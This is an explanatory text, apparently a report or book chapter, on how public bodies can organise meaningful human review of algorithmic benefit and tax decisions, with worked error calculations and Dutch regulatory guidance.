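Proving beforehand that review works can take a large number of test files. The housing office could give caseworkers 500 old files for which lawyers have already established the right answer, and hide 40 wrong results among them. If the caseworkers correct 24 of the 40 and wrongly change 14 of the 460 right ones, they remove ten mistakes on balance, and 63 per cent of their 38 deviations are right. But with so few deviations, the true share could plausibly lie between about 48 and 79 per cent, so the office could not quite rule out that review does no good. With 2,000 files and the same rates, the range would narrow to about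 56 to 71 per cent.

People may also be more careful in a test than in everyday work with a full queue, and the mistakes hidden in the test may be easier to spot than real ones. For predictions, the office would also face the selective labels problem. A small municipality could never repeat the Colorado trial, which needed 17 months and thousands of children to detect a modest effect. It could use results from elsewhere if its officials had similar information, powers and time, but it would need to check that they do.

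A strict burden of proof could also leave people worse off, because an agency that cannot show that review works may return to having officials decide without an algorithm. The Colorado families did worse under that arrangement. A fair test should therefore compare officials alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, wherever the law allows.

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. An applicant may want someone to listen to her, explain the decision and take responsibility for it, and she may have a claim to this even if the outcome stays the same. Officials can also apply hardship clauses that no score covers. An office might reasonably accept a few more errors in return for these benefits, particularly if the errors are small overpayments.

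This reply justifies review by someone who can do these things. A reviewer who never sees the applicant's letter cannot listen to the applicant, and it is unfair to make a reviewer answer for a result she may not change. An office can also test these functions, for example by including letters about illness or lost wages in the trial files and counting how many the caseworkers notice and address in their reasons. It could also give different caseworkers the same hardship request under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and compare who gets relief.

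## How can a public body organise review before a decision is issued?

Suppose a housing office receives 20,000 applications a year and its system gets 8 per cent of them wrong. The office wants reviewers to examine some of the results before the decision letters go out. It has to choose which files they review, design the screen they use and let them contact applicants. It also has to give them the power to change the outcome and enough time to review each file properly.

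The Dutch data protection authority has given detailed advice on most aspects of organising review. It published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after consulting in March on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft divides its four parts into components, with questions for the organisation.

| Part | Components | One of the questions, in short |
|---|---|---|
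| Human | All relevant factors; human discretion; competence | Could the reviewer make the decision without the algorithm? |
| Technology and design | Interface; amount, context and order of data; routine | Do all the results she sees come from the algorithm? |
| Process | Timing; workload; authority; support | Does she suffer for going against the algorithm? |
| Governance | Implementation; training; testing and monitoring | Did the organisation test the algorithm with reviewers? |

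The authority wrote the guidance for processes in which human intervention keeps a decision outside the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR. The guidance therefore contains little about which files an office should send to a person if the law allows the office to automate the rest.

### Choosing the cases

One option is to select uncertain results for review. If a learned model estimates a probability, the office can pick files close to the threshold. A rule-based system gives no probability, but the office can pick applications in which a small error would change the outcome, such as those with incomes between €24,000 and €28,000 when the limit is €26,000. This would not have helped the tenant, whose recorded income of €32,000 was well above that range. It can also miss a learned model's errors about people unlike those in its training data, because the estimated probability can be wrong but far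 from the threshold.

If the office selects only decisions that go against the applicant, a person sees every refusal, reduction and demand for repayment, and would have seen the tenant's file. But nobody would see mistakes in the applicant's favour, which can leave the applicant in debt later.

Missing or conflicting data often show that a case does not fit the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that draws the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. In the tenant's case, her recent wages conflicted with her tax record.

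Vulnerable applicants are harder to select for review, because the office often does not know they are vulnerable and the law restricts the use of health data. The form could ask whether a refusal would put the applicant's home at risk, and the system could send everyone who answers yes to a caseworker. Some people will be too embarrassed to answer. Others may say yes just to reach a human, which does little harm if there is enough staff.

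The office also needs to choose some files at random, because every other method depends on what somebody expected to go wrong. The authority suggests mixing these with the files selected by other methods. Reviewers who know this cannot assume that every file in their queue has a problem.

Being selected can itself become a burden. *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanatory note about the Dutch tax administration, warns that selection rules might repeatedly pick out chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and high care costs. It refers to a 2023 case in which the system had selected a woman's tax return partly because the tax office had corrected an earlier one. An office should therefore check whom it selects repeatedly, even if it selects files to help people.

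### How selection changes the number of errors

For a caseworker who corrects a share d of the wrong results and spoils a share f of the right ones, review reduces errors only if the share of wrong results in her files is higher than

f ÷ (d + f)

If a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the system's wrong results and spoils 8 per cent of its right ones, review does more good than harm only when the system is wrong in more than about 12 per cent of the cases she reviews. The housing office's system is wrong in only 8 per cent of cases, so reviewing everything would do more harm than good. Suppose the office instead selects 200 of every 1,000 files for review, and these contain 50 of the 80 errors. The system is wrong in 25 per cent of the selected files, so reviewing them would do more good than harm if the reviewer corrects and spoils results at the same rates.

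| Files reviewed | Errors among them | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors left in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All 1,000 | 80 | 48 | 74 | 106 |
| 200 at random | 16 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| 200 selected for likely errors | 50 | 30 | 12 | 62 |

The caseworker is equally skilled in each row, but how often the results she reviews are wrong changes. In practice, the selected files may also be harder than average, in which case she would correct fewer than 60 per cent of the errors.

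The 62 remaining errors include the 20 she missed and the 12 she introduced. The other 30 are in the 800 files that nobody opened, and only a random sample of those files can reveal them. The sample has to be large enough, because 20 files would contain no errors nearly half the time, compared with about 2 per cent of the time for 100 files. A second caseworker should confirm any change to these results, because fewer than 4 per cent of them are wrong and the check would otherwise probably add errors.

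### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

The first thing a person reads tends to influence how they judge the rest, an effect known as anchoring. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore warns against starting a file with a label such as "potential fraudster" or showing a risk score in red. A bare score of 0.5 is not much better, because the reviewer cannot tell what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. If a list sorts people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may also be more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer.

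For the housing office, a sensible screen would start with the legal question of what the applicant's current income is. It would then list each source with its date, such as "tax record, last year: €32,000" and "payslip, April: €1,330", followed by anything the applicant has written. The system's result would come last. The Colorado teams worked in a similar order, hearing the caller's allegation before anyone looked up the score.

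The screen should also show what is missing. Respondents to the consultation said that people tend to focus on visible information and ignore the rest, according to the authority's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). A line such as "no wage information since January" would prompt a reviewer to look for a payslip even if the applicant had not sent one.

The authority suggests testing whether the process leaves enough room for human judgement by having a reviewer decide several cases before the algorithm does and then comparing the answers. It calls this cognitive forcing. An occasional test takes little time. Using the method for every file would take much more, and the office would first need evidence that it improves decisions.

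The authority also recommends breaking the reviewer's routine, for example by sometimes naming a specific risk, such as burglary, instead of giving a general score. It admits that a different presentation may lead to a different decision. The added alertness does not seem worth this risk in benefit decisions, because two tenants with the same income might get different answers depending on which version of the screen the caseworker saw. The office could instead keep caseworkers alert by adding test files, which affect no real applicant, to their queues.

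### Access to the file and the applicant

A reviewer who sees only the data the system used can check the calculation but will seldom discover that a fact is wrong or outdated. In the authority's view, the decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer cannot consider other relevant data, including anything the person concerned can add.

A reviewer can sometimes spot an algorithm's mistake from the file alone. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm may treat an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, while a person sees that somebody misplaced a comma. In another, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late on a day when he was at the dentist. Unless the appointment is on file, his manager has to ask him why he was late.

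People may experience a request for more information as an accusation, and data protection law forbids an office from collecting more than it needs. A caseworker should therefore ask only for the one document that settles the doubtful fact. For the tenant, this was her new employment contract. Six months of bank statements would have revealed much about her that the office did not need to know.

The office also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In Michigan, failure to answer led to a finding of fraud. It would be better to try again through another channel, such as by telephone after a letter, and to have the caseworker decide on the available evidence if that also fails.

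### Authority and a second opinion

A reviewer may have the formal power to change a result but be unable to use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee. He sees that the system has linked the warning to the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to change anything. The housing office should write down which changes a caseworker may make alone, such as correcting an income, and show her where to make them.

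What managers and trainers tell a caseworker also matters. In the Polish job centres, the handbook stated that the system recorded every correction. A trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would "have to explain themselves". The authority wants organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes, though it adds that wrong decisions may have consequences. These demands are easier to reconcile if the office judges how well a caseworker investigated the file, whatever she decided.

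An organisation's own interests can also put pressure on reviewers. In one of the authority's examples, an intermediary assessing insurance claims instructs its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A housing office that has overspent its budget could apply similar pressure less openly, by questioning every approval but no refusals.

Reviewers need a second opinion on difficult cases. One respondent to the consultation recommended writing down what a reviewer can do if she doubts the algorithm or its result. The authority describes a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide the substance of a case work with colleagues who understand the algorithm. In the tenant's case, the caseworker could judge the payslips herself and ask a colleague in IT why the system had ignored them.

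A second reader can also catch some of the caseworker's mistakes. With the selected files, the caseworker deviates 42 times per 1,000 applications and is right 30 times. Suppose a colleague checks all 42, stops 6 of the 12 wrong deviations and mistakenly stops 3 of the right ones. Total errors fall from 62 to 59. Checking only deviations would make agreeing with the algorithm the easier choice, so the office can also send the colleague 42 randomly chosen results that the caseworker accepted. These would contain about five of the errors she had missed.

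### Time and staff

If the office selects a fifth of its 20,000 applications for review, it has 4,000 reviews to do a year. At 45 minutes each, they take 3,000 hours. A full-time caseworker might have 1,200 hours a year for files after holidays, training and meetings, so the office needs two and a half caseworkers. At the rates above, the reviews would remove a net 360 errors a year, or one for about every eight hours of work.

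The second readings would take another 420 hours if each lasted 15 minutes. Reviewing a yearly random sample of 400 other files, at 45 minutes each, would add 300 hours. The office would then need just over three caseworkers.

A manager might try to save money by cutting each review to 15 minutes, which would reduce the 3,000 hours to 1,000. Suppose the caseworkers then corrected only 30 per cent of the wrong results and still changed 8 per cent of the right ones to wrong ones. They would remove a net 60 errors a year instead of 360, so the office would lose five sixths of the benefit to save two thirds of the time.

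The authority gives no standard review time because the time needed depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to see how long they take. An average can mislead if it becomes a daily target. Most of the housing office's files might take 20 minutes and a few might take three hours, so a caseworker who has to finish ten a day has good reason to avoid the difficult ones. Reserving hours for review would be better than requiring a set number of files.

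### From the draft to the final guidance

Government bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded to the draft. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary, many wanted clearer legal definitions, such as what counts as a "decision" under Article 22 and when a decision affects someone significantly. Some asked whether an algorithm was a suitable tool for a particular decision.

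Like Green, some respondents warned that organisations might shift responsibility onto individual reviewers, whose presence can make a system look legitimate. Others doubted that a public body that buys its software can insist on the features reviewers need. The housing office could state in the contract that it will pay for the system only if it includes a field for corrections.

Two of the respondents' criticisms seem too sweeping. The first is that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can clearly explain the data and the algorithm. This is a serious problem for predictions, but a caseworker who can establish someone's income from payslips does not need to understand the score used to select the file for her review. The second, made by some respondents, is that an algorithm should never produce a finished decision for the reviewer. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy,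 similarly wrote that the algorithm's role must be supportive, "not decisive or controlling". But a finished calculation can be useful if the reviewer can trace each step and change the input.

The final guidance keeps the four parts of the draft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), it also asks for adequate AI literacy. Several respondents had asked for attention to this. The draft had required only competence, including some understanding of the algorithm and basic statistics.

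In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority explained that the guidance does not define when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone substantially, as respondents had wanted, and promised to work on such concepts later. An office can therefore follow all the advice on review and still be unsure which of its processes legally require review.

Two weeks after publishing the guidance, the authority drew on it in its note to the tax administration. In the note, it warned that a decision may still count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hinders the official's review.

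### Asking the questions before building the system

Many problems with review start before there is anything to review, so the Dutch government has an impact assessment on human rights and algorithms, the IAMA. *Fundamental rights and algorithm impact assessment* (2022), an earlier English edition published by the Government of the Netherlands, describes it as a tool for discussion among the people responsible for a system. A legal adviser and an expert in the field participate in all four parts, and a citizen panel participates in one.

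The 2026 version covers human intervention under its question about the use of the output, but the answers to its earlier questions, about purpose and data, already limit what a reviewer can do. Suppose the housing office answers that it wants faster decisions and will use last year's tax records. If it consults an experienced caseworker at this stage, she could point out that many people apply because their income has just fallen, and the office could add a question about current wages to the form. Otherwise, reviewers will have to discover the problem one file at a time.

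Before a decision is issued, a public body should be able to name the person who may change the algorithm's result and the files that person will receive. Saying only that "a caseworker will check it" is not enough to organise a review.

### Two accounts of Dutch practice

It is hard to find out how much of this public bodies already do. In March 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the Dutch tax administration about the tools it used to select files. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter sent to the state secretary that August, the regulator wrote that the answers gave it "serious concerns".

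The tax administration had more than 100 such tools in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported that people intervened after selection for more than three quarters of them and that nobody did for nearly 15 per cent. For a small number, it did not know whether anyone intervened. Selection without human intervention is not always unlawful, since some selections have no significant effect on anyone. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the administration to find out whether this was true of the tools without human intervention, and whether the intervention was meaningful for all the others.

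For more than half of the tools, the administration had based the selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded where they came from. The missing records also weaken the review that does take place, because an official can hardly check whether an unrecorded assumption behind a selection is true for a particular taxpayer. The administration had not carried out an IAMA for any of the tools and had tested very few for bias.

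The authority asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test all the tools against the law. In an internal memo, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), the Dutch finance ministry acknowledged that the available information did not show whether the administration complied with Article 22, and promised to deliver the plan.

In the other, more reassuring account, many of the public service providers studied saw no connection between risk selection and the later assessment, because in their view an official treats a selected file like any other. This finding comes from *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm Pro Facto and the consultancy Hooghiemstra en Partners for a network of about 80 providers,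 with funding from the interior ministry. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 86 members, received 36 complete responses and held group discussions with 11 providers.

The interior ministry sent the study to parliament in June 2026 with a response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026). The ministry reported that an official always handles a selected file before taking any decision with legal effects, and concluded that there is therefore always meaningful human intervention.

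That conclusion does not follow. At Revenue NSW, the official who approved garnishee orders in bulk also handled them before they took effect. Drouen and colleagues did not investigate how officials used the tools, and some providers were still working out which tools they had. In the same letter, the ministry accepted that the study was too limited to generalise from.

The respondents may also be sincerely mistaken about their own work. An official who finds a file in the queue for risky cases knows that something about it looked wrong. The authority's draft cites research by Green and Chen, which found that people were more likely to see a risk when they were shown the algorithm's risk score. Few officials would notice this effect in themselves. A public body could test for it by giving two groups of officials the same 100 files and telling only one group that the system had selected them.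 If that group asks for more documents or refuses more often, knowing about the selection affects the assessment.

The two accounts do not necessarily contradict each other, since the authority counted tools at one organisation and the researchers asked many organisations about their general practice. The authority's findings seem more useful because it asked about each tool separately and followed up with meetings. The study relied on volunteers, and their own network had commissioned it. But the authority's figures are also self-reported, so "more than three quarters" is the share of tools for which the tax administration claims some human involvement.

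Neither account includes the people whose files the officials handled. Those people could not have said much about selection, because the providers in the study admitted that they do not mention it in their decisions.

Watching reviewers at work and measuring how long they spend on each file would give better evidence. The authority also suggests a form of mystery shopping, in which the organisation feeds in misleading data or results to see whether reviewers notice. It warns that monitoring can make staff more reluctant to challenge the algorithm, so the organisation should explain beforehand that it is testing the process.

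### When there are too many cases to review

Revenue NSW sent 1.6 million garnishee orders in a single year. Reviewing each one for 45 minutes would have taken 1.2 million hours, the work of a thousand full-time officials. If the law requires a person to exercise discretion in each case, a public body may be able to comply only by issuing fewer orders. Where full automation is lawful, people can still do useful work on the system as a whole.

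A public body can check a random sample of decisions before issuing them. Suppose a national agency makes 500,000 decisions a year and caseworkers check 400 chosen at random, which takes 300 hours. If 12 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 1.7 and 5.2 per cent, or roughly 8,500 to 26,000 decisions. Precision depends mainly on sample size, so a large agency can learn about as much from 400 files as a small one. But if 1 per cent of applicants have a protected address, the sample will contain only about four of them. An agency concerned about such a group has to sample it separately.

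Unless the office holds the decisions back until it has checked the sample, some people will receive wrong letters before it finds the mistakes. If the 12 errors have a common cause, such as outdated wage data, the office must also look for everyone else affected.

The office can prevent some of these mistakes by testing the rules before the system goes live. Lawyers and caseworkers would write a set of invented applications and agree on the right answer to each before running them through the code. Some should test thresholds, for example with incomes of €25,999, €26,000 and €26,001. Others should describe people whose circumstances have just changed, like the tenant. The office should run the same set again whenever someone changes the code or another agency changes the data it supplies. These tests find only the problems that somebody thought of, so it helps to base them on past complaints.

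The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects a public body to justify every criterion in its selection rules in advance, either from the law or through validated research. The body must also be able to show that the selection finds more violations than random checks would. If 6 per cent of randomly chosen returns contain a serious mistake and 7 per cent of the selected ones do, it is doubtful whether the tool justifies treating people differently.

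Finally, people can stop the system. CAIDP proposed a duty to terminate a system when human control is no longer possible or when the system fails to uphold human rights. Such a duty is useful only if a particular person has the authority to stop the system, preferably under criteria agreed beforehand. The housing office might suspend automatic decisions if the share of refusals rises from 30 to 40 per cent within a week, or if more than 5 per cent of the refusals in a sample are wrong.

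The office also needs a plan for incoming applications. Deciding all 20,000 by hand would take 15,000 hours a year, or more than twelve caseworkers, and tenants would wait months for money they need now to pay rent. The office could instead keep issuing grants automatically and hold only the refusals for a caseworker to review. If refusals make up 30 per cent of the total, this would mean 6,000 files a year and just under four caseworkers.

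## How should deviations be recorded, explained and used to correct the system?

When the caseworker replaces €32,000 with €16,000 and grants the tenant's benefit, she corrects one decision. Unless someone uses the first case to correct the system, it will still refuse the next applicant who has just lost half her wages. The office therefore needs a record of what the caseworker changed and why. A colleague may also need this record later to defend the decision or to treat a similar applicant the same way.

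### A useful record

For the tenant, a completed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic result | 12 May: refuse, income €32,000. 20 May, after correction: grant, income €16,000 |
| Data | Tax record for last year, retrieved on 12 May |
| System version | Housing benefit rules, version 4.2 |
| Official's decision | Grant, 20 May |
| Ground for deviating | Outdated fact: the statute asks for current income |
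| Evidence | Payslips for March and April, new employment contract |
| Time spent | 50 minutes |
| Could this affect others? | Yes, anyone whose wages have fallen since last year |

The record includes both results so that the correction still counts as a deviation. The caseworker could choose the ground from a short list, which lets the office count similar cases, and add a sentence of her own to explain to colleagues what happened. The evidence field only needs to name the documents, since copying their contents would spread personal data unnecessarily.

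The version number matters because the same application may get a different result after an update. According to the ministries' paper on Internetconsultatie, some learned models change only when people release a new version, while others adjust themselves. A version number is enough for the first kind, but for the second, the office would have to save the model's state at each decision. When the ministries published the paper in 2024, they believed Dutch public bodies used self-adjusting systems only in pilots, if at all.

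The time a caseworker spends on a file shows whether they had a realistic chance to examine it. The office should use this information to plan how many caseworkers it needs, not to set targets.

### Reasons for following the result

A caseworker who agrees with the system also needs to give reasons. If she refuses an application and says only that the system calculated an income above the limit, the applicant doesn't know which income it used or whether anyone checked it.

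The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which the ministries quote in their paper, derives this from the existing duty to give reasons. In its view, a reader must be able to reconstruct the decision from the reasons. If the authority could not have reached the decision without an algorithm and does not mention the algorithm, the reader cannot reconstruct the decision, and the authority already breaks the Awb.

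The Raad van State developed a similar requirement in disputes about AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen deposition. It held in 2017 that people are at a disadvantage in court if a program is a "black box" to them, so the authority must publish its choices, data and assumptions without waiting for a request. In 2018 it made this duty more practical by requiring the authority to provide the main data about the specific case on its own initiative, but standard data and calculation models only on request. By analogy, the housing office would have to tell the tenant that it used €32,000 from last year's tax record, which would be enough for her to see the mistake.

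Some Dutch agencies told people much less than this. The ministries reported in the same paper that the Social Insurance Bank (SVB) used algorithms to determine entitlements and described them in a public register, but did not explicitly mention them in its letters. The driving licence agency (CBR) explained its automated decisions in a privacy statement on its website. Someone who received a decision from either agency would have to suspect that an algorithm was involved before looking for the explanation.

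The decision letter should also tell the citizen what the official did, because a statement that "a member of staff was involved in this decision" would tell them almost nothing. Suppose the office correctly refuses an application from a man who earns €31,000. The letter could say that the system took this amount from last year's tax record, and that a caseworker compared it with his payslips for March and April and found no significant change. He would then know what to send if his wages have fallen since April. If nobody examined his application, the letter should say so.

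When an official deviates from the system's result to the citizen's disadvantage, the letter should give the facts behind the decision. The man whose tax record showed €20,000 but whose payslips added up to €30,000 needs to know about the payslips. The letter should also mention that the system had proposed to grant the benefit, because he may want to ask why the official used the payslip figure instead. The tenant needs only a short explanation because she got what she asked for, but the office still needs the full record.

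### The debate about changing the Awb

Members of the Dutch parliament wanted the law to be more explicit. In one motion, the MP Van Baarle asked the government to study how every decision could state whether it was based on an algorithm or on risk profiling. In another, the MP Slootweg asked it to strengthen the position of citizens when a public body's mistakes result from its use of algorithms. The ministries responded with the 2024 paper, in which they asked whether the Awb needed additional rules.

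The paper drew sixteen responses. Van Marum (2025), in *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, a letter to parliament from the state secretary for digitalisation, grouped the main points into four themes:

- Many respondents wanted public bodies to be more open about the role of algorithms in individual decisions.
- Several wanted more information about the systems themselves, so that journalists or researchers could check whether an algorithm disadvantages a group.
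- Courts need more expertise. The Council for the Judiciary wondered whether a specialised investigating judge could help, but wanted research first.
- Public bodies want specific rules they can carry out. The association of municipalities (VNG) did not want to leave it to them and the courts to work out what general principles require.

A.C.M. Meuwese and other legal scholars made the most concrete proposal. They would add a provision to Article 3:46 of the Awb, on the duty to give reasons. A public body that used an algorithm to take a decision would have to explain in understandable language which data it used and which decision rules it applied. The digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom made a similar proposal.

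As van Marum describes it, this provision would cover the data and the rules but not human involvement, so an office could comply fully without revealing whether an official had opened the file. The provision also suits a rule-based system better than a learned model, whose "rules" may be thousands of weights that the person concerned could not interpret.

Parliament could add a duty to state what an official checked, if anything. But offices might then paste the same reassuring sentence into every letter. Generating the sentence from the caseworker's record could prevent this. If she entered no evidence, the letter would say that nobody checked the application.

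In his letter, van Marum agreed that more was needed, but promised only to investigate changes to the Awb. He announced meetings with public bodies, legal aid providers and the judiciary about what the reasons for a decision must contain so that people can challenge it effectively. The answer might differ between a fully automated decision and one in which an algorithm only selected the file. He also wanted to find out what citizens need to know and collect good examples of how public bodies already explain their algorithms. He suggested putting part of the explanation in the letter and the rest online, and warned against norms that exist only on paper.

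The letter included no date for a decision on the Awb. A related study on making laws that algorithms will carry out fell behind schedule. Van Marum explained in Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025), a letter from that December, that he had not yet been able to commission the study because suitable research organisations had no capacity. He also promised to tell the senate before the end of 2026 whether the government would make human rights assessments of algorithms more binding.

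The separate bill to strengthen the Awb's safeguards also changes the duty to give reasons, but not specifically for algorithms. Van Marum kept the scholars' proposal out of the bill. The government sent parliament a letter about its progress in September 2026 (1848.nl, *Stand van zaken wetsvoorstel Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*, 2026).

### When only deviations need a justification

Asking officials for reasons only when they deviate makes following the system the easier choice. This concern came up in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), a study of Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society organisations.

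The municipality emphasises in its public algorithm register that caseworkers have the final say. One civil society adviser pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which they decide. Caseworkers might, the adviser suggested, have too little time to disagree with Avola, and have to justify each deviation in a report that quality staff then check. De Troya and colleagues could not establish whether caseworkers feel this pressure, because none took part in the study.

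Without a justification, however, a caseworker could lower a friend's debt, or two caseworkers could treat the same hardship differently without anyone noticing. If the caseworker records "eviction notice, letter from landlord" for the father whose debt fell to €300, a colleague can give the next tenant with an eviction notice the same relief, but not if the only entry is "special circumstances".

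The office can reduce the imbalance by also asking caseworkers to add a line when they accept a result, such as the fact that decided the case and the document they checked it against. In the housing office, caseworkers would review 4,000 files a year, deviate in about 840 and accept the result in about 3,160. If the extra line takes a minute per file, it adds about 53 hours of work a year.

Quality checks can create the same imbalance. Suppose a colleague checks all 840 deviations and 840 of the accepted results. A caseworker who deviates is certain to have her work checked, but if she accepts the result, the chance is only 27 per cent. Checking a random tenth of all 4,000 files would make the chances equal and take less time, but the colleague would see only about 24 of the roughly 240 deviations that are wrong. The office could still check every deviation that harms the citizen, since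 those mistakes are the most serious, and take a random sample of everything else.

### A limited budget for discretion

An office might also consider limiting the number of deviations. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) analyse what a caseworker would do under such a limit. They aim to describe how officials ration their deviations when supervision, time or scarce housing places constrain them, and do not propose the limit as a protection against arbitrary decisions.

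In their model, a caseworker can override the standard rule only a fixed number of times over a fixed period. For each case, she sees how much an override would improve the outcome. Let this gain be Δ, let τ be the number of cases left, including the present one, and let k be the number of overrides left. V(τ, k) is the total benefit she can expect if she uses her overrides as well as possible. She should override if

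Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is what she can expect to gain by saving one override for later. Suppose an override gains nothing in half the cases, two months of stable housing in a quarter, and ten months in the remaining quarter. The average gain is three months, so with two cases and one override left, she should use it now only if it gains at least three months.

With three cases and one override left, she can be more selective. The next case has a one in four chance of being worth ten months, and if it isn't, she can save the override for the last case, which is worth three months on average. The threshold is therefore 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75 months. If she had two overrides for the three cases, the threshold would fall to 1.25 months.

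Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions of gains, how often the caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution, not its scale. If all gains doubled, the thresholds would double too, and she would make the same choices. She should wait for exceptional cases if a few offer very large gains and most offer little, but she has less reason to wait if the gains are fairly similar.

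The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, United States, from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. They used their own judgement, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a simple decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides. When more households had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to place a household in a shelter if the tree assigned it to transitional housing. The odds of an override were also 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

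This fits the idea that officials ration their deviations but does not confirm the model. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the Monday peak, for example if households that wait over the weekend arrive with harder problems.

A budget for overrides would conflict with equal treatment if it were a rule for administrative decisions. In the example with three cases left, a family that would gain two months gets an override if the caseworker has two left, but not if she has only one. Someone has to go without when transitional housing has only a few places, but the tenant has a right to her benefit, and the office could not refuse it on the ground that her caseworker had used up that month's corrections. An office may also create a budget without meaning to, for instance if every deviation needs the signature of a manager who has time for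 only ten a week.

### Why the deviation rate misleads

The share of results that officials change does not show how well they review, because a low share can mean either that the system makes few errors or that officials miss them. Suppose officials review 1,000 results and change 20 of them, or 2 per cent, all correctly. Other officials then decide the same 1,000 cases independently, without seeing the result or the first decision, and find that 100 results should have been changed, including those 20. The first reviewers therefore missed 80 of the 100 errors.

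A higher rate is not necessarily better. In the table below, three offices each review 1,000 results, of which 100 are wrong.

| Office | Results changed | Rightly changed | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Offices B and C deviate at the same rate, but B has achieved nothing and C has corrected every mistake. Office A never makes a wrong change, so a review of only its deviations would give it a perfect score.

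The independent officials could decide a random 200 of the 980 results that Office A accepted, rather than every case again. If 16 turn out to be wrong, the share of all 980 that are wrong is probably between 5 and 13 per cent. The reviewers would then have missed at least about 50 errors, which is enough to show that most of the errors got through.

Changes in the deviation rate are also hard to interpret. The rate may fall because the system has improved, because caseworkers are tired of writing justifications or, as in the Polish job centres, because they adjust the input instead. A breakdown by ground is more useful. If 60 of an office's 70 deviations in May cite "outdated income", the office knows to check its income data.

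The municipality that uses Avola did not track error metrics, according to its human rights assessment, which De Troya and colleagues read. When asked about them, the municipality answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". This may be true, but nobody can check it without counting the errors.

### Changing the rule or the model

Someone has to read the records, look for repeated grounds and have the authority to act on them. In the municipality de Troya and colleagues studied, complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the case. The researchers thought it possible that nobody combined the complaints to look for patterns, in which case the developer would never receive a request to correct the program. Similarly, in Robodebt, the tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department continued to use it. In an earlier consultation on the Awb, Amsterdam's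 metropolitan ombudsman recommended that public bodies help their complaints staff detect problems with AI in time.

If 60 caseworkers' records in one month cite outdated income, the housing office should first ask its lawyers whether the caseworkers are right, because caseworkers can share a misconception. For example, if they keep rejecting self-employed people's income figures out of distrust, the office should correct the caseworkers rather than change the rule.

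In this case the lawyers would agree with the caseworkers. The office should stop automatic refusals for applicants whose wages have recently fallen, add a question about current wages to the form, and change the rule to use the answer. It should also rerun its test cases before releasing version 4.3. If the correction works, "outdated income" should largely disappear from the records, and the deviation rate should fall.

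Retraining a learned model is riskier. Suppose a model keeps flagging theatre technicians and other people with irregular incomes, and caseworkers find nothing wrong with 40 of them. Adding these cases to the training data may help, but caseworkers reviewed only people whom the model had flagged, so the new data would not reveal mistakes among the people it didn't flag. The model would also learn any biases the caseworkers have. The office should therefore add randomly selected files that independent officials have decided, and compare how the old and new versions perform for different groups before it switches.

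Relief for hardship should not go into the training data as if the original calculation had been wrong. If the same kind of hardship keeps recurring, the office can write a policy for it, provided the law gives it the power and officials can still consider unusual cases.

### Reopening earlier decisions

A new rule helps only future applicants. If the office used the wrong income for two years and refused 6,000 people a year, 12,000 refusals may contain the same mistake. The tenant got her benefit because a caseworker happened to see her file. If the office refused someone with the same wages a year earlier, that person has just as strong a claim to equal treatment, even if she never objected.

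The office can use the version numbers to find out when the faulty rule came into use, and so how far back to look. Waiting for people to object would mainly help those who know how to, so the office could search the 12,000 refusals for people whose wages at the time were at least a quarter lower than their tax record showed. If it finds 900, reviewing them at 45 minutes each would take 675 hours, or a little over half a year for one caseworker. It could write to people whose wage data it no longer has, explaining the mistake and asking for old payslips.

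If the mistake came from another authority's data, the office has to warn everyone else who used that data. Van Marum's letter mentions a standard, then still in development, for logging how public bodies process each person's data. The standard would make data traceable through a chain of organisations, and the government was considering giving citizens access to the logs. With such a log, the tax authority could see which offices had used an incorrect income figure and ask them to check their decisions.

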